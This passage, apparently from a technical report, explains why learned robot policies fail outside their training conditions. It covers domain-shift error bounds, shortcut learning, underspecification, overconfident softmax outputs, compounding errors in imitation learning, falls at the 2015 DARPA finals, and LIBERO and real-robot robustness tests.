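Testers can sometimes say something about a new place before they have any results from it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new domain. The classifier, h, answers yes or no to each input, for example whether an image contains an obstacle. S is the source domain, where the training data came from, and T is the target domain, where people want to use the classifier. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the limit is:

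ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the classifier's error in the source domain, which an ordinary test estimates.

The second term, ½ d(S, T), measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains in ways that this type of classifier can detect. Any two classifiers that the training method could have produced disagree with each other at some rate in each domain, and the term is the largest gap between those two rates across all such pairs. Engineers can estimate it from unlabelled images alone by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The better that classifier separates them, the larger the term.

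The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any one available classifier achieves across the two domains. If λ is large, no available classifier does well in both, so training in the source domain can't be expected to produce a good one for the target.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. In the target domain, the error rate of h is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than in the source domain. In the source domain, the two disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these terms gives the limit.

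If a classifier has an error of 2% in the laboratory, ½ d(S, T) is 10% and λ is 3%, its error in the field is at most 15%. But if the field images look nothing like the laboratory images, ½ d(S, T) can approach 100%, and the limit no longer rules out any error rate. The classifier may still work in the field, but its laboratory error doesn't guarantee that it will.

The terms also respond to different kinds of shift. Darker images increase d(S, T). If the images stay the same and the right answers change, d(S, T) is zero and only λ increases. Engineers can't measure λ beforehand because it depends on the right answers in the new domain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it "nonestimable" and says it reflects how hard the adaptation problem is from the start. This limits the theorem's practical use. Low test error and similar-looking images are good signs, but they guarantee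 low error in the field only if some classifier would work in both places.

The theorem covers yes-or-no answers to independent inputs. A robot's actions affect its next camera images, so its errors can also build up during a task, and the limit doesn't account for that.

### Why networks learn the wrong cues

A network sometimes fits its training data by using a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the task, which researchers call shortcut learning. Sinha and colleagues describe a household robot that identifies objects partly by their background. Since pans usually appear in kitchens, the robot may fail to recognise a pan on a sofa.

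In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a shortcut on a real robot arm. They took π0, a vision-language-action model already trained on large robot datasets, and fine-tuned it on two sets of demonstrations. In one set, a camera at viewpoint A filmed the arm carrying out one instruction. In the other, a camera at viewpoint B filmed it carrying out a different instruction with a different object. When they then gave the robot the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out the first. It had learned to choose its action by the camera angle and was ignoring the instruction.

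In the training data, the camera angle perfectly predicted the right action. A test with the same two pairings of instruction and camera angle would not have revealed a problem, because a policy that followed the camera angle would have acted the same way as one that followed the instruction. Xing and colleagues exposed the shortcut by swapping the pairings, then tried two ways of removing it.

| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score (0 is best) | Success in swapped pairings |
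|---|---|---|
| The two original pairings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With computer-generated images from the opposite viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

People assigned the shortcut score by judging to what extent the viewpoint made the robot perform the wrong task. The third object worked because its instruction appeared with both camera angles, so the angle no longer determined the action.

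The formal definition of a shortcut divides the factors behind each observation into u, which determine the right action, and v, which do not. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on v. This can happen when u and v are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v).

Large robot datasets tend to have this problem because they combine collections from separate laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes that many generalist models learn from. They found little variety within each part of it and little overlap between the parts. For two equally large collections with no factors in common, they calculated how strongly v predicts u, on a scale from 0 to 1:

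Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety within the two collections, measured as entropy in bits. If each laboratory has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the value falls to one third. Overlap between the collections can reduce the value further.

More variety can also lower performance. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The tested model's success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task. Variety helps when it breaks the link between the task and its surroundings.

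The real-arm experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately built the false cue into it. It shows that a broadly trained model can pick up such a cue in fine-tuning, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Xing and colleagues also saw signs of it in three models trained on Open X-Embodiment. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently went to pick up a can of coke, a task from a different part of the dataset. The researchers didn't identify which features of the scene were responsible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports similar behaviour in some more recent policies, which still make the original grasping movement after testers remove the object. It cautions that this alone doesn't prove memorisation.

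### Equal scores, different behaviour

A shortcut may be the best strategy available in the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. The ink predicted cancer well in the training images because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. It would be missing in use, when the network is supposed to help make the diagnosis. Using the ink improves accuracy on such images, so a second network trained the same way would probably have the same fault.

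D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with cases where the training data don't settle which cues the network should use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same test error. Suppose every mug in a robot's training data is white and has a handle. One network may find mugs by their colour and another by their shape, and both may score 98% on the test. In a kitchen with blue mugs, only the network that uses shape will keep working.

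The random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, can affect which of these networks the engineers get. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such arbitrary choices, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The models scored about the same on ordinary tests, but their results varied on stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to check particular kinds of behaviour. If the stress tests had simply been harder, all the models should have done worse by about the same amount. The variation indicates that the training data did not determine which network training would produce.

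None of those models controlled a robot, but robot vision networks are trained in much the same way. If the same result holds for them, a good field record describes one particular trained network. A company that retrains the network on the same data, with the same method, and gets the same test score may still see different behaviour in the field, so the old record is weaker evidence about the new network than it appears.

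D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour an application requires, and describe three types of stress test. Testers can break down an existing score by subgroup, such as day and night. They can collect new test data that differ in a known way, for instance from another camera. Or they can change one detail of a single input and check whether the output changes when it should, as Xing and colleagues did when they swapped the viewpoints. Each test requires someone to suspect a particular weakness beforehand. D'Amour and colleagues also found that making a network rely on sensible cues need not reduce its ordinary test score.

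### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs

A robot would be safer if its network's confidence fell whenever it received an unfamiliar input, because the robot could then stop or call for help. Often the confidence stays high. Most classification networks calculate a score zₖ for each category and convert the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

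The results always add up to 100%, even if the right category is missing, as it was for the surrendering soldier. A high percentage means only that one score is well above the others, not that the image closely resembles anything in the training data. For example, scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the first category 97.6%. Training sets these scores for familiar images but doesn't force them to be close together for unfamiliar ones. Sinha and colleagues note that softmax outputs are often "confidently wrong" on unfamiliar data.

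Engineers can calibrate a network so that, for example, it is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%. But calibration is an average over situations, so the match between confidence and accuracy may disappear at night if the engineers calibrated with daytime images. Sinha and colleagues say that calibration is generally difficult to maintain when conditions shift. The ICRC gives the example of a car whose vision system labels an object "89% stop sign", and asks what this means for the car's reliability, whether the figure should be 99.9%, and how anyone could be sure of reaching that level when the figure is only an estimate.

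One partial remedy uses underspecification. Engineers train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning, since networks that agree on familiar images may disagree on unfamiliar ones. This can fail if they have all learned the same shortcut. Networks trained on Xing and colleagues' original data, where the viewpoint always matched the instruction, might all have followed the camera angle and agreed on the wrong action.

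### Reliability and predictability

A high score in a fair test is evidence of reliability, which the ICRC defines by how consistently a system works as intended and how rarely it fails. Predictability means knowing what the system will do in a particular situation. In the narrow sense, this is knowing how the system works, and in the broad sense, it is knowing the outcome.

The ICRC illustrates the difference with an anti-personnel landmine. A mine may go off every time something heavy enough presses on it, which makes it reliable. It is also predictable in the narrow sense, because its mechanism is simple and fully known. But the person who lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when, so the outcome is highly unpredictable. A better trigger wouldn't change that, because the uncertainty comes from the surroundings.

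A factory welding arm is predictable in a narrow sense. If an engineer knows that a part is two centimetres out of place, they can say exactly where the arm will put the weld. A learned policy may succeed more often with misplaced parts, but its builders may be unable to predict which ones it will miss or what it will do when it misses. This makes its failures harder to guard against, even if they are less frequent.

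According to the ICRC, a machine's reliability and predictability depend on its environment, how it interacts with that environment and the complexity of its task, as well as on its design. The air varies less than a street does, which is one reason engineers can more easily ensure that an aircraft autopilot is reliable and predictable than a self-driving car. Operators can improve predictability by limiting the task, the area and the length of time a machine works on its own. In the delivery example, leaving aside the flooded paths, an operator who kept the robot indoors whenever it rained heavily would raise its success rate from 80.6% to 98% without changing the robot, but would give up 30% of the deliveries.

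## Why do small errors grow into failed tasks?

A robot's mistakes affect its later inputs, because its actions move the objects in front of the camera and often the camera itself. An image classifier does not have this problem, since mislabeling one photograph does not change the next. Small mistakes grow because each one moves the robot into a less familiar situation, a process roboticists call compounding error.

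### One grasp, step by step

Suppose an arm has learned from demonstrations to pick up a bottle and put it in a crate. In every demonstration, the expert lowered the open gripper around the middle of the bottle, closed it and lifted.

Suppose a robot's policy was trained on an expert's demonstrations of putting bottles in a crate, and the robot lowers its gripper a centimetre too far to the left. One finger touches the bottle first and tips it. The next camera image shows a leaning bottle, half hidden by the gripper. No demonstration contains an image like this, because the expert never tipped a bottle. The policy still has to output an action, and the closest match in its training is to close the gripper and lift. The fingers close on the bottle's sloping shoulder, and the bottle slips out and rolls away. The policy now receives an image of an empty table, and may well move the empty gripper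 to the crate.

This is a covariate shift that the robot caused itself, since the light, the table and the bottle were the same as in training. More demonstrations of good grasps wouldn't help much. The paper *PGDG* (2026) cites earlier work showing that standard demonstrations contain too few failures and corrections. It is also impractical to gather data on every state a robot might encounter, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

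### How fast the cost can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a policy that imitates an expert. Let T be the number of steps in the task. Let ε be the policy's error rate per step, meaning how often it picks a different action from the expert in situations the expert reaches. Each step costs between 0, if all is well, and 1, if it fails completely. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's, then:

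J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The two factors of T have different origins. The chance that the policy leaves the expert's path at some point during the task is at most Tε. Once it has left, it could make a mistake at every step, for a total of at most T mistakes. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of T²ε on the expected number of mistakes.

With an error rate ε of 0.001 and a task of T = 100 steps, the bound is 10, equivalent to ten completely failed steps in an average run. If each error affected only one step, the total would be Tε, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task would raise the bound to 40 but the total only to 0.2.

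Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach this upper bound. Since ε is an average over all the steps, the errors could all fall on the first step. The policy would then have a 10% chance of going wrong immediately and losing all 100 steps, so the average loss would be 10, equal to the bound. If the errors were spread evenly and none could be corrected, the average loss would be about 4.9.

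### Teaching the way back

The same paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training data in the situations the policy itself gets into. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels each situation it reached with the action an expert would have taken there.
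4. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat the last three steps and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the bottle example, the leaning bottle would enter the training data in the second round, perhaps labeled "open the gripper and back away".

If the final policy has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always set the bottle upright within five steps, u is about 5, and the bound for 100 steps at an error rate of 0.001 is 0.5 instead of 10. If the bottle smashes, not even the expert can recover, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. The error rate may also be higher than before, because the policy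 has to learn the right action for a wider range of situations.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods. It is less convenient on a physical robot, which has to make real mistakes while an expert stands by. *InfraVLA* (2026), a study of robot navigation, uses a common variant in which a supervisor takes over once the robot has left the demonstrated path, and only the drive back to the path becomes training data. The supervisor was a route-planning program in the study's simulations but would be a human operator on a real robot. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) gets more training data from each intervention by generating many slightly altered versions of it.

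In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) train robots to recover from errors without new data from an expert. They alter the robot's reading of its own position in existing demonstrations, then train the policy to rejoin the original movement by the end of a planned sequence. The method made several kinds of policy more robust on 51 simulated tasks. It can teach an arm to return to its path, but probably not how to handle a bottle that has already tipped.

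Quadratic growth isn't inevitable even without such methods. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which depends on how much probability the policy gives to the expert's actual choice. Under the older analysis, a task ten times as long could need 100 times as many demonstrations to keep the total error the same. They proved that ten times as many are enough if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and one policy covers all the steps. They also proved that methods like DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions, although they expect that querying the expert does help in practice. Their main results assume that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly.

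### When growth is exponential

The T²ε bound counts each action as either right or wrong. This works for a video game with a few buttons, but a gripper can move to infinitely many positions, and a learned policy will almost never choose exactly the same one as the expert. Even if the policy is always within a tenth of a millimetre of the expert's position, its error rate is about 100%, so the bound is useless.

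Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured how large the deviations are and how they grow. Both depend partly on whether the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. A hanging pendulum is stable, while a broom balanced on a fingertip is unstable.

For some tasks in unstable systems, every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations provably makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. The error in use is at least the training error times 2ᵀ, apart from a constant factor and up to a ceiling. Ten steps are enough to multiply an error by about a thousand.

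More surprisingly, errors can also grow exponentially in stable systems, by a factor of at least 1.05ᵀ over T steps, or about 130 over 100 steps. This result covers "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to changes in the situation, have no memory, and add the same randomness (if any) everywhere. Both results concern the worst case, so they prove that such tasks exist but don't show that any particular everyday task, such as folding a towel, is one of them.

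A policy's own corrections can make small errors grow, because an expert who never strays doesn't show how the system reacts to corrections, and the policy may learn the wrong ones. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which an uncorrected deviation doubles at every step. The deviation either stays on the same side or switches sides each time, and the policy doesn't know which. Pushing back by twice the deviation cancels it in the first case but makes it quadruple at every step in the second. A policy with memory could try one push, observe the result and change direction, but a simple policy without memory can't.

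In one simulation, the policy did worse and worse in use as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. An engineer who looked only at the held-out error would have thought the policy was improving.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why two common practices help. One is action chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions between observations, as in the control cycle of a vision-language-action model. Observing less often gives bad corrections fewer chances to build on each other. This works if the system is stable without the policy. Many robot arms come close to this because a built-in controller pulls the hand towards the position the policy commands.

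The other practice is to add small random disturbances during the expert's demonstrations, so that the recordings show how to correct them. This can also work in an unstable system if the expert can keep it steady. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in theory, training does not require repeated rounds of questions to the expert. Exponential error growth is therefore a risk mainly for policies trained on clean, narrow demonstrations, especially in unstable activities such as walking on two legs.

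### The arithmetic of long tasks

Longer tasks fail more often even if errors don't grow. If a task has n stages, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A robot with a 99% success rate at each stage completes a 50-stage task 60.5% of the time, and one with a 95% rate completes a 20-stage task 35.8% of the time. To complete the 50-stage task 90% of the time, a robot needs a success rate of about 99.8% at each stage. Compounding errors make this worse by lowering the success rate of later stages.

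These figures hold only if one failed stage ruins the task. If the robot corrects a share r of its failures before moving on, each stage succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r.

| Share of failures put right | 50 stages at 99% | 20 stages at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Half | 77.8% | 60.3% |
| Nine in ten | 95.1% | 90.5% |

Recovering from errors can matter more than avoiding them. In a task with 20 stages, a robot that succeeds at each stage 99% of the time but never recovers from a failure completes the task 81.8% of the time. A robot that succeeds at each stage only 95% of the time but recovers from 90% of its failures completes it 90.5% of the time.

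But real failures are rarely independent. If the gripper missed because the camera is out of alignment, a second attempt will probably miss too, and a dead motor may spoil every later stage. The robot also has to detect when a stage has failed and track which stages it has completed. According to Understanding AI, Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes of its past by compressing its observations into text. The same article says that current models aren't yet reliable enough to string together tens or hundreds of different subtasks. Taking out a household's trash and frying an egg, two recent challenge tasks that their author classed as "long horizon", take no more than five minutes each.

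### Where the first error comes from

Even a policy that always chose the expert's action would go slightly wrong on a real machine. Joint friction changes with dust, temperature and leaking oil, so the same command moves the arm by different amounts. Play in worn bearings leaves the hand slightly away from its calculated position. Contact is even harder to predict, because a small difference in where a finger touches an object can determine whether the object slides, tips or stays put. Sensor noise shifts every measured position. Delay has a similar effect on moving objects. If a camera image arrives a tenth of a second late and a conveyor belt moves at half a metre per second, an object on the belt is already five centimetres from where the image shows it.

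Engineers often train policies in simulators, which leave out or simplify many of these effects. The sim-to-real gap is the mismatch between simulator and physical world that makes a simulated skill fail on a real robot. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand, found that simulators often supply perfect readings of object positions and joint angles, simplify motor behaviour, and treat objects mainly as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces. Detailed physics takes more computation, so simulator designers give up some realism for speed.

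*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that policies trained with simple random noise in a simulator may fail when the real noise depends on the situation and persists over time. A policy can average out errors that change at random from one reading to the next, but not a sensor error of two centimetres to the left that lasts a whole minute.

The remedy depends on which part of the simulator is wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) suggests running identical commands in the simulator and on the robot and comparing the responses. Overshooting or unexpected slipping points to the physics, while a correct plan carried out in the wrong place or at the wrong time points to the sensors. The simulator's test of success can also be wrong, for example if it counts a part as inserted because it has reached the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

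### Falls at the 2015 DARPA finals

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, showed in public how small errors can bring down a robot. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 23 teams competed in the 2015 finals. Each had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, getting out of it, using a drill and climbing stairs. The teams worked over a communications link that the organisers degraded for much of the time to imitate a disaster.

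*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, combines the teams' own reports with videos of the event. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Several teams used the Atlas humanoid, which was too top-heavy and too weak in the arms to get up reliably.

Some of the causes were tiny. KAIST, the winning team, had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. Three teams had software bugs that they had missed despite extensive testing in simulation and on replicas of the course.

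Robots often pushed or pulled themselves over. Atkeson and colleagues think researchers had neglected this problem in favour of outside disturbances such as shoves. Their team, WPI-CMU, wrote software that estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and stopped the robot if its balance was in danger. During the drill task, their Atlas began to push itself over. The software froze it, and a remote operator moved it back into balance. The robot never fell in the finals. The software didn't have to work out what had gone wrong or how to fix it, because stopping prevented a worse action and gave a person time to step in.

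The robots in the finals relied largely on task-specific plans and human guidance, so the results don't test the theorems about imitation. People also caused many of the failures. All of the top six teams reported major operator errors that led to a fall, a failed task, a reset or a long delay.

### What humanoids do now

Humanoids have improved a lot since then. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to Understanding AI, while the fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. The Thai news site MGR Online reports that some kickboxing robots in the 40-kilogram class stood up by themselves after a punch or a fall. But people still had to carry fallen robots off the gymnastics floor, and staff removed a robot long jumper on a stretcher.

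In October 2026, the Chinese company Unitree showed the H2-X, a new robot intended for security and emergency rescue. The robot lost part of a leg after a failed side flip, according to *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo, drawing mixed reactions* (Global Times, 2026). *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (Mint, 2026) describes an earlier accident in Shenzhen, where a dancing robot stumbled over a step, regained its balance and carried on, then fell in the same spot. It had corrected its posture but apparently not the routine that took it back to the step.

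Getting up from a fall mostly involves the robot's own body and the floor. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything." A bottle, a pillow and a bag of chips each react differently when a gripper touches them, so recovering from a bad grasp takes a different skill for each. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) lists replanning after surprises, such as a stuck bolt or a child darting into the kitchen, among the abilities that general-purpose robots still need. He also warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts. Such a video shows that a robot can complete a stage but not how often, and the chance of completing a long task depends on that success rate raised to the power of the number of stages.

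## How far does performance fall when conditions change?

Researchers measure the effect of new conditions by changing one thing in a familiar scene and running the robot again. In recent tests of this kind, policies that had succeeded more than 90% of the time ranged from almost unaffected to failing every time, depending mainly on what changed. A new tabletop texture makes little difference to most trained policies, but moving the camera can make a good one fail completely.

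### The LIBERO tests

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a widely used set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations of these tasks and test it on the same tasks. Many models now score above 90%, but the test scenes closely resemble the training data, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will work in new conditions.

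LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, two successors from 2025, kept LIBERO's tasks and changed the scenes. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance and starting positions, the wording of the instruction and the surroundings, and LIBERO-Plus applies progressively harder changes. Both mainly make changes before the robot starts moving. LIBERO-Pro2.0, from 2026, adds changes during the run, such as an object that moves as the arm reaches for it.

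The researchers tested 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks, two from each of LIBERO's four groups. They made 22 kinds of change before the run and 20 during it, and watched videos of every altered scene to check that the task was still possible. Most of the success rates are multiples of 1/60, which suggests 60 runs for each combination of policy, change and pair of tasks.

When conditions stayed the same, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of runs. Changes made before a run lowered the success rate by an average of 32 percentage points, and changes made during a run lowered it by an average of 26.5. A high score under unchanged conditions did not reliably predict a high score under changed ones. FastWAM initially scored higher than π0.5, at 97.8% compared with 93.3%, but when conditions changed during the run, it fell to 70.1% while π0.5 fell to 73.8%.

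These averages combine harmless changes with severely damaging ones. The table shows success rates for three of the policies under some of the changes made beforehand, in percent and averaged over the four groups of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, and Cosmos Policy is a video-prediction model fine-tuned to control a robot.

| Change made before the run | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy |
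|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 93 | 98 |
| Texture of the work surface | 93 | 94 | 97 |
| Reworded instruction | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Contrast or colours of the scene | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| Irrelevant clutter | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Target replaced by another object of its kind | 50 | 51 | 54 |
| Target moved or turned | 36 | 73 | 64 |
| Destination moved or turned | 26 | 64 | 52 |
| Height of the destination or its support | 17 | 36 | 33 |
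| Camera moved or turned | 15 | 0 | 38 |
| Obstacle that narrows the path | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| Delayed or altered control timing | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Changes to texture, wording, colours and clutter reduce performance only slightly, and they leave the correct movements the same. Most of the changes that reduce performance more require a different movement. Moving the camera is an exception. The arm can still follow its old path, but the same spot on the table now appears at a different place in the image, so a policy that learned to turn image positions into arm positions will reach for the wrong spot.

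The changes that do the most harm differ between policies. Altered timing cut the success rate of 15 of the 17 policies to 5% or less, but X-VLA still succeeded 72% of the time and LingBot-VA 87%. LingBot-VA also succeeded 89% of the time with the obstacle, but only 22% when the testers reshaped a part such as a rim or an opening. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 86% of the time with the reshaped part.

The choice of cameras can also make a policy more robust to one change but less robust to another. One version of OpenVLA-OFT doesn't use the usual wrist camera. When testers moved the cameras, this version succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 15% for the standard version, possibly because some of the moves affected that camera. But when an object blocked the external camera's view of the target, it succeeded in under 2% of runs, compared with 66% for the standard version.

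### Changes during a run

Moving the target while the arm was approaching lowered success rates more than moving it beforehand. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 5%, Cosmos Policy's to 22% and π0.5's to 50%. Moving the camera, however, can do less harm during the run than before it. LingBot-VA succeeded 6% of the time when the camera was moved before the start and 61% when it was moved during the run, perhaps because the policy had already done part of the task with a normal view.

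The researchers also tested whether policies benefit from live images. In some runs they briefly froze the camera images, starting just before the change, so the policy kept receiving the old view. When an obstacle appeared in the arm's path, π0.5 succeeded 21% of the time with live images and 41% with frozen ones. Cosmos Policy's rates were 9% and 50%. A policy that could avoid the obstacle should have done better with live images. Both did worse, so the unfamiliar picture was apparently a bigger problem than the obstacle itself.

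In a further experiment, pausing after the change raised average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies, to about 90% or higher, but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Replaying the movements from an undisturbed run lowered average success for all five. The experimenters triggered the pause, but a robot in the field would have to detect the change itself.

### From 89% to zero

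In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) studied how little data a broadly trained model needs to learn a new task. They began with π0.5, which failed every attempt at LIBERO's ten longest tasks. After fine-tuning on a single demonstration of each task, it succeeded in 33.5% of runs. They then froze the model and used trial and error to train a small additional network to correct its actions, with task success as the only goal. That raised the average success rate to 91.2%.

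Next, they applied changes from LIBERO-PRO to the tasks where each change made sense. They ran each task 50 times with each of three separately trained versions of the policy.

| Change | Tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects' colours, textures or sizes | 5 | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| Shape of the target object | 4 | 92.5% | 29.0% |
| Starting positions of two objects swapped | 5 | 88.7% | 0.0% |

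After the swap, none of the 750 runs succeeded. Kowshik and colleagues point out that a swap can require the arm to approach from another direction or do the steps in another order. The training also did little to teach the policy to distinguish an object from its usual location, since each object started in roughly the same spot in the demonstration and the practice runs. Relying on location instead of recognizing the object would be a form of shortcut learning.

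Results for new shapes varied widely around the average. A differently shaped black bowl lowered success only from 98.7% to 90.7%, probably because the old grasp still worked. For a mug, success fell from 89.3% to 20.7%, and in two tasks with cans of soup it fell below 3%. The policy also failed when the researchers replaced a book with another kind of object, but they tested this on only one task.

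A swap isn't always so damaging. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the official version of π0.5 still succeeded 65% of the time after two objects changed places. Another model, MolmoAct2, succeeded 71% of the time, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 6% of the time. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But both tested π0.5, so the fall to zero probably has more to do with learning from one demonstration in one arrangement than with the model's design. Another test by Kowshik and colleagues, in which they moved objects by up to 20 centimetres, supports this. By gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice, they recovered most of the performance of a policy trained on 50 demonstrations, without adding any demonstrations.

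### Does fine-tuning turn a generalist into a specialist?

Fine-tuning a broadly trained model on LIBERO may in effect make it a specialist in LIBERO's scenes, and some evidence supports this. π0.5 could do none of the ten long tasks before training on them, and its success afterwards depended heavily on a particular arrangement of objects. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also describes high-scoring models that made nearly the same movements when testers replaced the instruction with meaningless words, and models that reached for a target's usual place after the target had moved. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

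Other results suggest that the models retain some of what they learned in their broad training. Kowshik and colleagues' policies coped well with new colours and textures, an ability they could hardly have learned from one demonstration. The researchers attribute this robustness to the original model, because the small correcting network added little ability to interpret images. The policies also coped with reworded instructions, but this is weaker evidence, because a policy that ignores its instruction will succeed just as often when the wording changes.

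The label "specialist" therefore fits these fine-tuned copies fairly well for tasks and layouts, but less well for the appearance of objects and surfaces. Fine-tuning on more LIBERO tasks didn't make them noticeably more robust. A version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on all four groups averaged 59.3% after changes made beforehand, compared with 58.9% for the standard version.

Training on altered scenes had mixed results. A version of OpenVLA-OFT that also learned from LIBERO-Plus data averaged 59.2%, no better than the others. But *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports gains from fine-tuning π0.5 on ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks, chosen to teach it five kinds of change. On tasks left out of this training, its average success under those changes rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% for obstacles, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% for moved cameras.

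### Tests on real robots

The largest set of real trials with one policy comes from Liao and colleagues, who fine-tuned π0 to control a UR5e robot arm. The three tasks were picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a green block inside. They varied the object's position on the table, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. They tried 804 combinations on each of the first two tasks and 723 on the third, a total of 2,331 trials at roughly one minute each.

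The demonstrations covered two opposite quarters of the table, two table heights and two camera positions. The tests added the other two quarters, a third height and a third camera position.

| Condition | Distance from the training conditions | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Object position | About 15 cm | Largest |
| Camera viewpoint | About 75 cm | Slightly smaller |
| Table height | 2.5 cm | Smallest |

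Liao and colleagues scored how much of the task the robot completed, giving it, for example, 1.5 points out of 2 for touching the block without grasping it. This gives more detail than counting successes, but the scores aren't directly comparable with LIBERO's percentages. The researchers warn that the ranking depends on the size of each change. If they had moved the objects only slightly, they might have concluded that position hardly mattered.

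The new table height was halfway between the two used in the demonstrations, and the new viewpoint was between the two familiar ones. A table higher or lower than any in training might have reduced performance more. The policy also did much worse at the lower of the two training heights than at the higher, although it had learned from equal numbers of demonstrations at both.

The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind tested a different set of changes on the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team used versions of a vision-language-action model trained on a year of demonstrations by remotely operated robots. It compared eight versions under familiar conditions, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks, such as packing a lunch bag. It then tested five versions under new conditions. The study included more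 than 1,600 real trials, each scored as a success or a failure.

The changes were a red, green or blue cloth in the scene, an unfamiliar soft toy beside the working objects, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the policy that did best in familiar conditions, performance fell least with the soft toys, even those 25 to 30 centimetres long. It fell more with the cloth and most with the new object. All five policies had low success rates with new objects.

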